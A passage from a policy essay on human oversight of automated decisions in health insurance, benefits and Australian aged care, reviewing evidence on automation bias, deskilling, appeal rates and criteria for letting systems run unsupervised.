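In August the patients and UnitedHealth were arguing over whether the company could add a late defence to the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). The patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. Under the judge's latest timetable, the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*).

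### Why few appeals reveal little

In September 2026, social media posts presented the lawsuit as news and said that UnitedHealth's AI had a "90% error rate", as Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, points out. But the complaint's 90% is a reversal rate among people who appealed. Let a be the share of denials that people appeal and r the share of those appeals that succeed. If appeals always reach the right answer, the share of all denials that are wrong lies between

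a × r and a × r + (1 − a)

The lower limit assumes that every unappealed denial was right, and the upper limit assumes that they were all wrong. With the complaint's figures, the limits are 0.18% and 99.98%, so the share of denials that were wrong could be almost anything.

Patients who appeal may have unusually strong cases or a doctor willing to write letters, which would make the reversal rate too high an estimate for all patients who were denied. But very ill people may be the least able to appeal, even when their cases are strong. An insurer may also reverse a denial because the doctor has sent a missing document, in which case the first decision could have been reasonable given the original file.

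Even the 0.2% may not apply to these patients. PBS News Hour reported the same share from federal data on 49 million denials in 2021, but those data cover plans sold on the government's insurance marketplace. KFF, a health policy research group, found that people appealed 11.7% of Medicare Advantage insurers' refusals to approve care in advance in 2023, and that 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The share that would be overturned if every refusal were appealed could therefore be anywhere from about 10% to 98%. That range is still very wide, but the lower limit is useful because it counts only refusals that were actually overturned, at least in part.

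Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired a congressional committee, made a similar inference about PxDx. She noted that about 80% of certain other Cigna denials were overturned. According to ProPublica, she wrote that if those figures were at all illustrative, PxDx was making patients pay for care that their insurance should cover. The comparison may not hold, because PxDx handles smaller bills, which patients may give up on more easily.

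### Experiments on people who watch machines

Researchers can measure how many errors a reviewer misses by planting the errors themselves. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews early experiments of this kind, many of which used flight simulators. In one from 1993, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in whenever it missed a fault. They caught only 33% of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, compared with 82% when it kept switching between good and poor. Volunteers whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them.

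These people were able to see the faults, but they had other work to do and the system behaved predictably, so they stopped looking. A claims office creates similar conditions when it gives its staff a full workload as well as a queue of machine decisions to approve.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how people respond when other evidence plainly contradicts a machine. Students in a simulated cockpit all had accurate gauges, and some also had a computer aid. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

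Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that neither training nor instructions reliably prevent it. Working in a team doesn't prevent it either. Sending staff on a course or adding a second signature after an error may therefore not prevent the next one. The EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias, but awareness alone seems to do little.

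Experience helps somewhat. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists gave the right assessment 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did so 82% and 46% of the time.

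*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) found a smaller but still worrying effect in a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. One group got sound advice throughout, and the other got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The group with sound advice averaged 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with some flawed advice averaged 73%.

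The trial was small, and real systems are rarely wrong in half of their cases, as this one was. The high error rate probably made checking easier for the doctors than it would be in real work, because someone who has spotted one bad answer has a reason to look harder at the next.

The design of the task matters as well. At Cigna, a doctor could refuse 50 claims with a few clicks but would have had to open a file to find a reason to pay one. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check an AI's suggestions. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

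### Whether people and AI do better together

A reviewer can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. The combination usually beat the people alone, but on average it did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The gap was small but clear, at 0.23 standard deviations.

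Across the experiments, combining people with AI tended to improve results when people were better on their own and to worsen them when the AI was. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The losses were in tasks that involved making a decision. In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, the results leaned towards gains, though few of the experiments covered such work.

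Some arithmetic shows why a better system can get less out of the same reviewer. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of the system's errors but also wrongly change 1% of its correct decisions. For 10,000 decisions:

| | System wrong in 10% of cases | System wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewers miss | 300 | 30 |
| Right decisions they make wrong | 90 | 99 |
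| Errors after review | 390 | 129 |

The reviewers remove most of the weaker system's errors but add to the stronger one's. In general, if e is the system's error rate, c the share of errors the reviewers catch, and f the share of right decisions they spoil, review reduces the number of errors only when

e × c > (1 − e) × f

The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to 2023. Models have improved a lot since then, so there are now probably more tasks where the AI does better alone, on average, than with a reviewer.

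This is a good argument for leaving routine work to machines, but it treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose the 10,000 decisions are all refusals by the stronger system. The review then pays 70 people who were owed the money and 99 who weren't. The total number of errors rises, but most people would think it worse to deny 70 patients their treatment than to pay 99 bills by mistake.

### Users who stop approving each step

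As people gain experience with AI agents, they become more likely to stop approving each action. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examines how people use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent asks permission before many kinds of action by default, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

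Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.) Anthropic suggests that experienced users still supervise, but have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. On the most complex tasks, the agent itself stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

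This may well be a sensible way to supervise a coding agent, because people stop paying attention when they approve a hundred harmless commands in a row. But the data measure how often users interrupted, not how many mistakes they caught or missed. Programmers also have advantages that a benefits office lacks. They can usually run the code to see whether it works and restore an earlier version if it doesn't, and they suffer the consequences of mistakes themselves. If a caseworker interrupts an agent after it has stopped a payment, the family has already lost the money, so the agent was in effect running unsupervised.

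### Assessors who could not change the result

Cigna's doctors could have overruled the computer but spent no time on the cases. Australia's aged-care assessors can spend up to three hours on a complex case but have been unable to overrule the computer. After the assessment, the Integrated Assessment Tool, the subject of the complaint in Chaney's policy paper, sets the person's funding for care at home with what the Australian National Audit Office calls a rules-based algorithm.

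Since 1 November 2025, an assessor who recommends ongoing home support has had to accept the level of funding that the tool produces. According to internal documents released by the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026), assessors can override the tool to recommend a short-term programme or residential care, but not to move someone from one level of home support to another. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessors' employers, though it promised to be "supportive and educational".

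At a Senate hearing in April, Senator David Pocock asked what the point was of having an official sign a decision they can't change. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a department official replied that the signing official provides a "check and balance" by confirming that the answers in the tool describe the older person accurately. Notes that assessors type in their own words help with the support plan but don't affect the funding.

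Checking the answers is useful, but it can't help when every answer is right and the result is still wrong. An aged care assessment tool repeatedly underestimated how urgently people with motor neurone disease needed help, according to Liao in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. The disease can disable someone within months. An assessor in the same room would probably have noticed the urgency, but the government had to create a separate priority pathway for these patients in June 2026.

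The department argues that removing the override makes assessments more consistent. It told the Senate that under the old system, people with similar needs got very different support depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, 20% to 25% of packages were approved at level four, the highest level, but in some places 60% were. Kahneman and colleagues found the same problem among insurance underwriters. Unlimited overrides could bring it back to these assessments, but the department could have limited overrides without removing them, for instance by requiring a written reason and a second assessor's agreement.

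It also removed the override on little evidence. In 2023 it had tried out the tool's questions in 22,002 assessments, and the consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed whether the data were fit for building the funding levels. Taylor Fry took into account that a person might still make the final decision, and the review's scope did not include whether the system would be good enough without one. According to an article in Aged Care Insite, no studies show how well such assessments predict the services people need.

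The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on the tool on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and hadn't complied with two Robodebt royal commission recommendations, one on explaining automated decisions and one on auditing them. Without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". The department had published information about the algorithm earlier that month, but it wasn't yet clear whether outside experts could reproduce a result from that information.

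The Ombudsman didn't test whether the results were clinically right or estimate how often they were wrong. The review figures don't establish this either. Liao reports 989 requests for review since November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole previous financial year. By early June the department had finalised 606 of them. It had changed 132 decisions and upheld 92, and most of the other requests were withdrawn or had no legal standing. The department therefore changed 59% of the decisions it either changed or upheld, or 22% of all finalised requests.

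The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let the officials who sign the decisions replace the tool's result with their own decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of the tool is due in the first half of that year.

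The Senate passed a broader opposition bill to restore the override, although the governing Labor party voted against it (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). Aged Care Insite later reported that Labor had moved to shut down debate on the bill.

### American rules on who may refuse a claim

Several US states have responded to cases like PxDx and nH Predict by allowing only clinicians to refuse care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting an AI or other software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may do so, after considering the patient's own history, their circumstances and the treating doctor's recommendation. Insurers may still approve claims automatically.

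A signature alone doesn't satisfy this law, because the clinician has to consider the record. But the law sets no minimum review time, so someone has to check whether the clinician did. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in the summer of 2026, goes a little further. It requires a medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Regulators could enforce such rules with records that insurers may already have. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled, and even someone without medical training could tell from it that 60,000 cases in a month is too many to review properly.

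Insurers reasonably object to the cost of manual review. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing every rejection manually would require many more doctors and add to the price of medicine. However, Cigna could have kept paying small bills, which would have cost less than reviewing them and harmed no patient.

State laws also don't protect everyone. Federal law governs Medicare Advantage, which is why the nH Predict plaintiffs lost several of their state claims. The federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers in 2024 that they may use software to help predict how long a patient will need care, but that a prediction alone can't justify ending that care.

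The same agency started a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments in traditional Medicare, such as skin substitutes and some knee surgery. A licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay. But the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when it doesn't pay for care they judged inappropriate. Although the agency adjusts the companies' payments for quality, a clinician who often disagrees with the software will still cost the company money.

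### What a working check needs

A reviewer needs enough time both to read the case and to disagree with the machine. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a form, a written reason and a conversation with a manager, the average time per case will overstate how carefully people look at the cases that matter. An office can reduce this problem by asking for a short reason either way.

The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the machine. In Michigan, where the agency later reversed 44% of the fraud findings that staff had worked on, calling the claimant would have been more useful than rechecking the same averaged wages. It also helps if reviewers form their own view before they see the system's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways of presenting an AI's advice. Designs that made people think first, for example by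 having them decide before they saw the advice, reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice did, but didn't eliminate it. People liked these designs least.

A reviewer who expects to get in trouble for each disagreement has less authority to overrule than the written rules suggest, so the court's order on discipline and pay at naviHealth could be important.

Staying attentive is the hardest condition to meet, because it gets harder as the system improves and errors become rarer. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images like those from a baggage scanner. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Someone who reviews 200 decisions a day from a system that errs once in 1,000 cases will come across about one error a week.

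Routine work tends to get the weakest checks. The cases are short, so managers allow little time for each. The reviewer usually sees the same records the system used, and errors are rare enough that people stop expecting them. Supporters of automating routine tasks first are right that human approval often adds little here, but that doesn't make the system's errors less harmful, and an office that drops the check needs some other protection.

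Agreement rates don't show whether a check works. A reviewer who accepts 99% of a system's decisions may not be paying attention, or the system may be right 99% of the time. Airport security services add fake images of weapons to X-ray pictures, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many threats they miss. An office can do the same with invented cases, as long as it sends no letters about them. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors and also find 30 real ones, the system probably made about 50 real errors (30 divided by 0.6), and the reviewers missed about 20 of them. That estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, which is likely because whoever invents them can only include mistakes that somebody has already thought of.

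## Whether staff keep the skill to step in

Someone who couldn't decide a claim alone will have trouble telling when a machine has decided it wrongly. Most offices that automate routine work still have staff who learned to do it by hand, so for a few years these offices can assume that someone will be able to spot the machine's mistakes. Deskilling, in which people lose the ability to do a task because a machine now does it, could go unnoticed until the system fails.

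### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's classic account of automation in industrial control rooms, starts with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. They also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

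Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level, but one who has spent months watching a screen may overshoot and have to correct. That operator can't easily tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or the last adjustment was wrong. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, even though theirs has faded from lack of practice.

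Knowledge fades too, because people find it hard to recall what they rarely use. They also learn how a plant behaves mainly by operating it and seeing what happens, so a classroom course is a poor substitute for practice. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

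Even a skilled operator needs time to learn what a process is doing before stepping in. Manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because people so rarely have to intervene.

### What people learn from easy cases

An office that automates routine tasks first does much the same as Bainbridge's designer. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, the better system escalated 531, of which 240 were unusual. Unusual claims rose from 3% of what the staff saw to 45%.

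Automation can still give experienced staff more practice with unusual claims. If 20 people used to share the 300 unusual claims, each got 15. If the office keeps four people to handle the 240 that are escalated, each gets 60. So Bainbridge's argument applies less strongly here than in a control room, where operators may go months without a failure. Claims staff could even get better at the kinds of hard cases the system escalates.

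Staff who mostly see escalated cases lose their sense of what is normal. Someone who has read thousands of ordinary pay records may notice that a salary starts oddly late in the quarter, but someone who sees mostly odd records has little to compare it with. This matters most for the unusual cases that the system fails to escalate, because they look ordinary.

Novices lose more than experienced staff when a machine takes all the simple claims, because they usually start with those, where a supervisor can quickly spot a mistake, and move on to harder ones later. Without them, a new employee's first case may be one that the machine couldn't process.

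### Doctors who work with AI on some days

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A standard measure of performance is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI to point out growths on the screen. The centres used the AI on some dates and not others, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

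The endoscopists, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

But the patients changed as well. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists, and examinations nearly doubled. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but not for how long the doctors spent looking, which they had no record of. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest at the start, which can happen by chance alone. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the patients probably still differed after the adjustment.

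Another figure in the study makes lost skill a less convincing explanation. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the 28.4% they found before they had it. That would make sense if the later patients had fewer adenomas. It would also be surprising if doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience lost a skill in three months while still using it in nearly half their examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less focused and less motivated when working without the AI.

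A Norwegian trial tested what happens after the AI is gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
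|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise to 39.5% was statistically significant. The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small change, though probably not a drop as large as the one in Poland.

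Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. This would be less reassuring for an office than for the doctors. If the office's system fails, staff have to work unaided that same day, as the Polish doctors did, without months to readjust.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Neither colonoscopy study tests Bainbridge's main worry, because all the doctors still did the whole examination themselves. Claims staff get far less practice than those doctors when a system closes 95% of cases.

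### Pilots, who have had autopilots for decades

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots, even those who rarely practised, could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but they had much more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant navigation error.

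The researchers also made some instruments fail and secretly disabled the warnings. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but when the heading indicator was faulty, only 63% checked it against the other instruments and 56% worked out the problem. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times. Office work mostly involves this kind of checking and diagnosis, so for a claims department, the worry from these results outweighs the reassurance from the pilots' manual skill.

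Casner's pilots were volunteers, so they may have been better than average. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues avoided most of this problem by having an airline schedule randomly chosen pilots. Each had to land by hand after the autopilot failed. Seven of the 27 long-haul captains flew outside the limits for keeping a licence, compared with two of the 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had over four times as many flying hours but averaged only 3.4 landings in the past month, compared with 16.6 for the first officers.

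The captains were also 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole gap. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann report a larger test of 126 randomly selected pilots, which found that practice predicted fine control better than total flying experience did. A manager relying on a claims officer's 20 years in the job should therefore ask how many claims that person has decided unaided this month.

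*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 pilots who were either still current or had not flown for 6 to 24 months. Gathering and combining information seemed to fade more easily than planning or communicating, but time away did not account for all the differences. Each group had only eight pilots, so the results can only suggest which skills are most at risk.

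### Programmers and claims handlers

Staff can only keep a skill they have already learned. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised trial from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a programming library (a set of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full answer if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

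The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person most needs to check a machine's work. The group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance.

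How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin sorted them into six patterns:

| How the programmers used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
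| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions might have learned more anyway. The quiz also came right after the tasks, and nobody tested what people remembered a month later. But *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result. People solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again, and those who let the AI replace their own reasoning tended to improve less.

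The evidence about claims handlers is much thinner. Chris Casaleggio, a regional director at a consultancy, asks in Claims Journal (2026) whether insurers are training people to adjust claims or merely to process them. As a new adjuster, Casaleggio interviewed a customer who mentioned driving back and forth to the airport. Casaleggio wrote this down and went on to the next question on the list. The customer was running a paid car service on a personal policy, which may not have covered it.

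Casaleggio made that mistake by following a script, without any AI, so automation isn't the only thing that can stop people thinking. But Casaleggio learned to ask follow-up questions from making that mistake in a routine interview. If AI does those interviews, it might ask about the airport trips, but a new adjuster won't learn the same lesson.

The consultancy Deloitte also says that adjusters' soft skills have steadily eroded. Neither article measures how well anyone decides claims, and there seems to be no study of claims handlers before and after automation. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that organisations in general have plenty of data on how people use AI but very little on whether they are still learning. The evidence therefore doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale, but such erosion would be hard to detect.

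### Lost skills that nobody misses

Many skills disappear without harm, because losing a skill is harmful only if someone will need it again. The US Postal Service, for example, now needs very few address typists, and it still delivers the mail.

Aviation is the best example for supporters of automation. In a 2013 bulletin, the European aviation regulator, EASA, warned that constant use of automation does not maintain manual flying skills, but also credited it with substantially improving overall safety. If pilots fly worse by hand but rarely have to, passengers can still be better off. The same could be true of an office whose system makes a third as many errors as its clerks did.

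AI can also help staff learn. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI now lets them do. More than a third described work they couldn't do before, and developers reported learning new skills along the way. These are self-reports, and someone can finish unfamiliar work with AI without being able to repeat it alone. Still, a trainee who can ask AI to explain a benefit rule 20 times has an advantage that earlier trainees lacked.

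Some systems may not need a human fallback. If a spam filter fails, staff could not check the mail by hand, so the provider needs a backup filter or an earlier version of the software.

A random audit works only if the auditors can decide a case themselves. If they learned the job by reading the system's decisions, they will tend to approve its mistakes, and the audit will measure little more than how often they agree with the system. Appeals have the same weakness. An office can probably manage with far fewer skilled people than before, but it still needs some.

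### Taking over within minutes, within weeks or never

How much skill an office has to preserve depends on how soon a person would have to take over. Bainbridge made a similar point about industrial plants. If a process is cheap and simple to shut down, it should shut down automatically. A person may be able to handle a failure that leaves several minutes to think, but one that leaves only seconds needs an automatic response. If no reliable automatic response exists and such a failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

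If the software that ranks calls by urgency stops, an emergency call centre has minutes at most to take over. Every shift therefore needs enough people who have ranked calls themselves recently. Meta has promised Brazil's election campaigns human review within two hours, which is almost as demanding, and staff say the company has cut many of its moderation teams.

A benefits office often has weeks to step in if its system for yearly reviews of claims breaks down, because it can keep paying everyone and postpone the reviews with little harm. Staff can use that time to relearn the work, as long as a few experts and good written guidance remain. New claims are more urgent, because a family without savings may not be able to wait even one week for a first payment.

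When the caseload is large, the number of staff can matter more than their skill. Suppose an office gets 10,000 claims a week, which 20 people used to decide at 500 each. It automates the work and keeps four people, who are out of practice and could decide only 300 each a week. If the system goes down for two weeks, they decide 2,400 of the 20,000 claims. Four people in full practice would decide 4,000, leaving 16,000 claimants waiting. Such an office needs a backup system, or a rule for making provisional payments, more than it needs training.

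Staff almost never need to step in for spam filtering or most address reading, so paying to preserve the skill of sorting letters by hand would be a waste.

### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge's simplest remedy is to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. The office could send a random 2% of its claims to staff, who decide them without seeing the system's answer. At 10,000 claims a week and 10 minutes each, this takes about 33 hours a week, or roughly one full-time job. Most of these claims will be ordinary, which helps experienced staff keep their sense of what is normal and gives novices cases to learn from. If staff also gather the evidence needed for a full check, the same work also serves as a random audit.

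Claimants whose cases are decided manually wait longer and may face more mistakes. If people get 3% of claims wrong and the system gets 1% wrong, 200 manual decisions contain about six errors instead of two. The office can catch many of these errors by comparing each manual decision with the system's before it takes effect and reviewing any claim where the two differ.

Staff need to practise making the decisions as well as carrying them out. Casner and colleagues doubted that flying by hand while following the computer's guidance was enough to keep pilots sharp. In their survey, 11 of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, but only two ever turned off the guidance too. A clerk who fills in a form with the system's suggested answer on the screen is in a similar position to a pilot who flies by hand but follows the guidance.

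People may also avoid manual work if it can get them into trouble. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* lists restrictive airline policies and pilots' fear of being flagged by flight-data monitoring among the obstacles to practice. Claims staff whose bonus depends on closing files quickly would have a similar reason to leave the manual queue to someone else.

Drills with planted errors cost less in an office than in a cockpit because an office can use old files instead of a simulator. Bainbridge advised against making the real system fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which people made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer only added to their work. Using invented cases, and telling staff to expect them from time to time, avoids most of this problem.

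The evidence for drills is mixed. Seven of the 16 pilots in Casner's study had at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three failures no better than the rest. With so few pilots, only a large benefit would have shown up, but Casner and colleagues suspected that airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures. Similarly, claims staff who drill only on averaged wages may not learn to spot other problems. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead, because trainers can't simulate faults that nobody has foreseen. In a claims office, staff could practise working out which missing document would settle a case.

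Rotating staff is another option. Haslbeck and Hörmann suggest moving pilots more often between long-haul and short-haul flights, where they land more frequently. An office could move people between escalated claims, the manual queue and appeals, but it would have to train everyone for several jobs and would lose some of the speed that comes with specialising. The suggestion is inferred from the finding that practice matters, not from a trial of rotation.

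Trainees need a supervisor who doesn't simply hand them the answer. Casaleggio describes a manager who answered requests for help by asking "What do you think we should do?" and then "Why?" An office could set up its AI to do the same for new staff, though this would slow the work.

An office would also have to check that the method works, and finished files won't show this. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, points out that two people can produce the same work with AI even if one has practised the skill and the other has let the AI replace the practice. To find out which trainees could take over, the office has to watch them decide some claims with the AI switched off.

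## Better criteria for letting a system run unsupervised

In the formula for the harm from unsupervised errors, n × e × h, routineness helps to estimate the number of decisions n and the error rate e. The harm per error, h, usually depends on how long the error lasts, so it is useful to split it up:

h = f + w × (t₁ + t₂)

Here f is the immediate, irreversible harm, and w is the harm for each week the error remains uncorrected. Someone finds the error after t₁ weeks and corrects it t₂ weeks later.

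Suppose an office gives a system two equally routine tasks, each with 10,000 cases a week and an error rate of 0.5%. One task is to send out notices. The system misdirects 50 a week, and each costs $2 to send again. The other is to check whether people still qualify for a benefit. The system wrongly stops 50 payments a week, and each family suffers $400 of harm a week for the eight weeks it takes to get the payment back. A week's errors then cost

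50 × $2 = $100 for the notices

50 × $400 × 8 = $160,000 for the benefit

Accuracy alone would bring the harm from benefit errors down to $100 a week only if the system made no more than one mistake in 320,000 decisions, or one every 32 weeks. Faster correction would be easier. If the office found and fixed every error within a week, the harm would fall to $20,000 even if the system were no more accurate.

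In the same example, the expected harm is one cent per notice and $16 per benefit decision. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors would prevent about $11 of harm per benefit decision, so a review that costs less than that could pay for itself, provided reviewers rarely change correct decisions to wrong ones. Reviewing every notice could never pay for itself, because it would prevent less than one cent of harm per notice.

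The $400 stands for hardship, since the office will normally repay the missed benefit later. Hardship rarely grows this evenly. A family may borrow from a relative in the first week but have lost its home by the eighth, so the formula undervalues early correction.

### How much one error hurts

Severity should mean the harm an error would do to the person least able to bear it, among the people the system will realistically decide about. Average harm would understate this, because most families can cope with a missed payment. A benefits office can ask debt advisers and former claimants what happened after past mistakes, and check how many recipients have no other income.

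An office can measure reversibility by entering a test error, asking for a correction through the channel the public uses, and counting the days until everything is back as it was. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts federal decisions into four levels of impact, from effects that are usually reversible and brief to effects that are irreversible and perpetual. The 2023 text requires a person to make the final decision at the upper levels, however routine the task. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and accountability, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

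An error also lasts longer if nobody notices it, or if the only person who notices can't get anyone to act. An office can count how many of the errors its auditors find had already been reported, and how many weeks that took. The US government collects something similar on refused unemployment claims. O'Rourke (2025) explains in *Workers Denied* that it publishes one rate for all improper denials and another that leaves out those the state had already corrected. The gap between the two rates shows how much ordinary appeals and corrections catch before the auditors arrive.

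### How well the office can know the error rate

An independent check is a way to establish the right answer that doesn't share the system's blind spots. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, proposes a way to measure independence:

ρ = (share of the system's own errors that the checker misses) / (share of errors from other sources that the checker misses)

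Here ρ is the checker's miss rate on the system's own errors divided by its miss rate on planted errors. (It is different from the correlation between errors in a batch.) A value of 1 means the checker is independent. Suppose a checker misses 10% of planted errors but 40% of the system's own, so ρ is 4. Of the 50 wrong benefit decisions a week, 20 get past the checker, rather than the 5 expected from the test with planted errors. A second AI model from the same family could easily perform like this, as could a person who reads the system's answer first. A payslip from the employer is a better check because it adds a new fact.

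To look for correlated errors, an office can sort past mistakes by cause and count how many came from the most common one. It can also ask how many decisions would go wrong if a single record, rule or model were faulty.

To assess stability, the office can count last year's changes to the law, the software and the mix of cases, and record how long it took for the system to reflect each one. Someone also has to read new laws to check whether they affect the system.

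Exposure to manipulation depends on whether someone who gains from a wrong answer can influence the system's inputs. The office can pay people to try to get false claims through. Ghanem also counts an action as exposed if it affects the safeguards, for example by changing an alarm's threshold.

### Discretion and fallback

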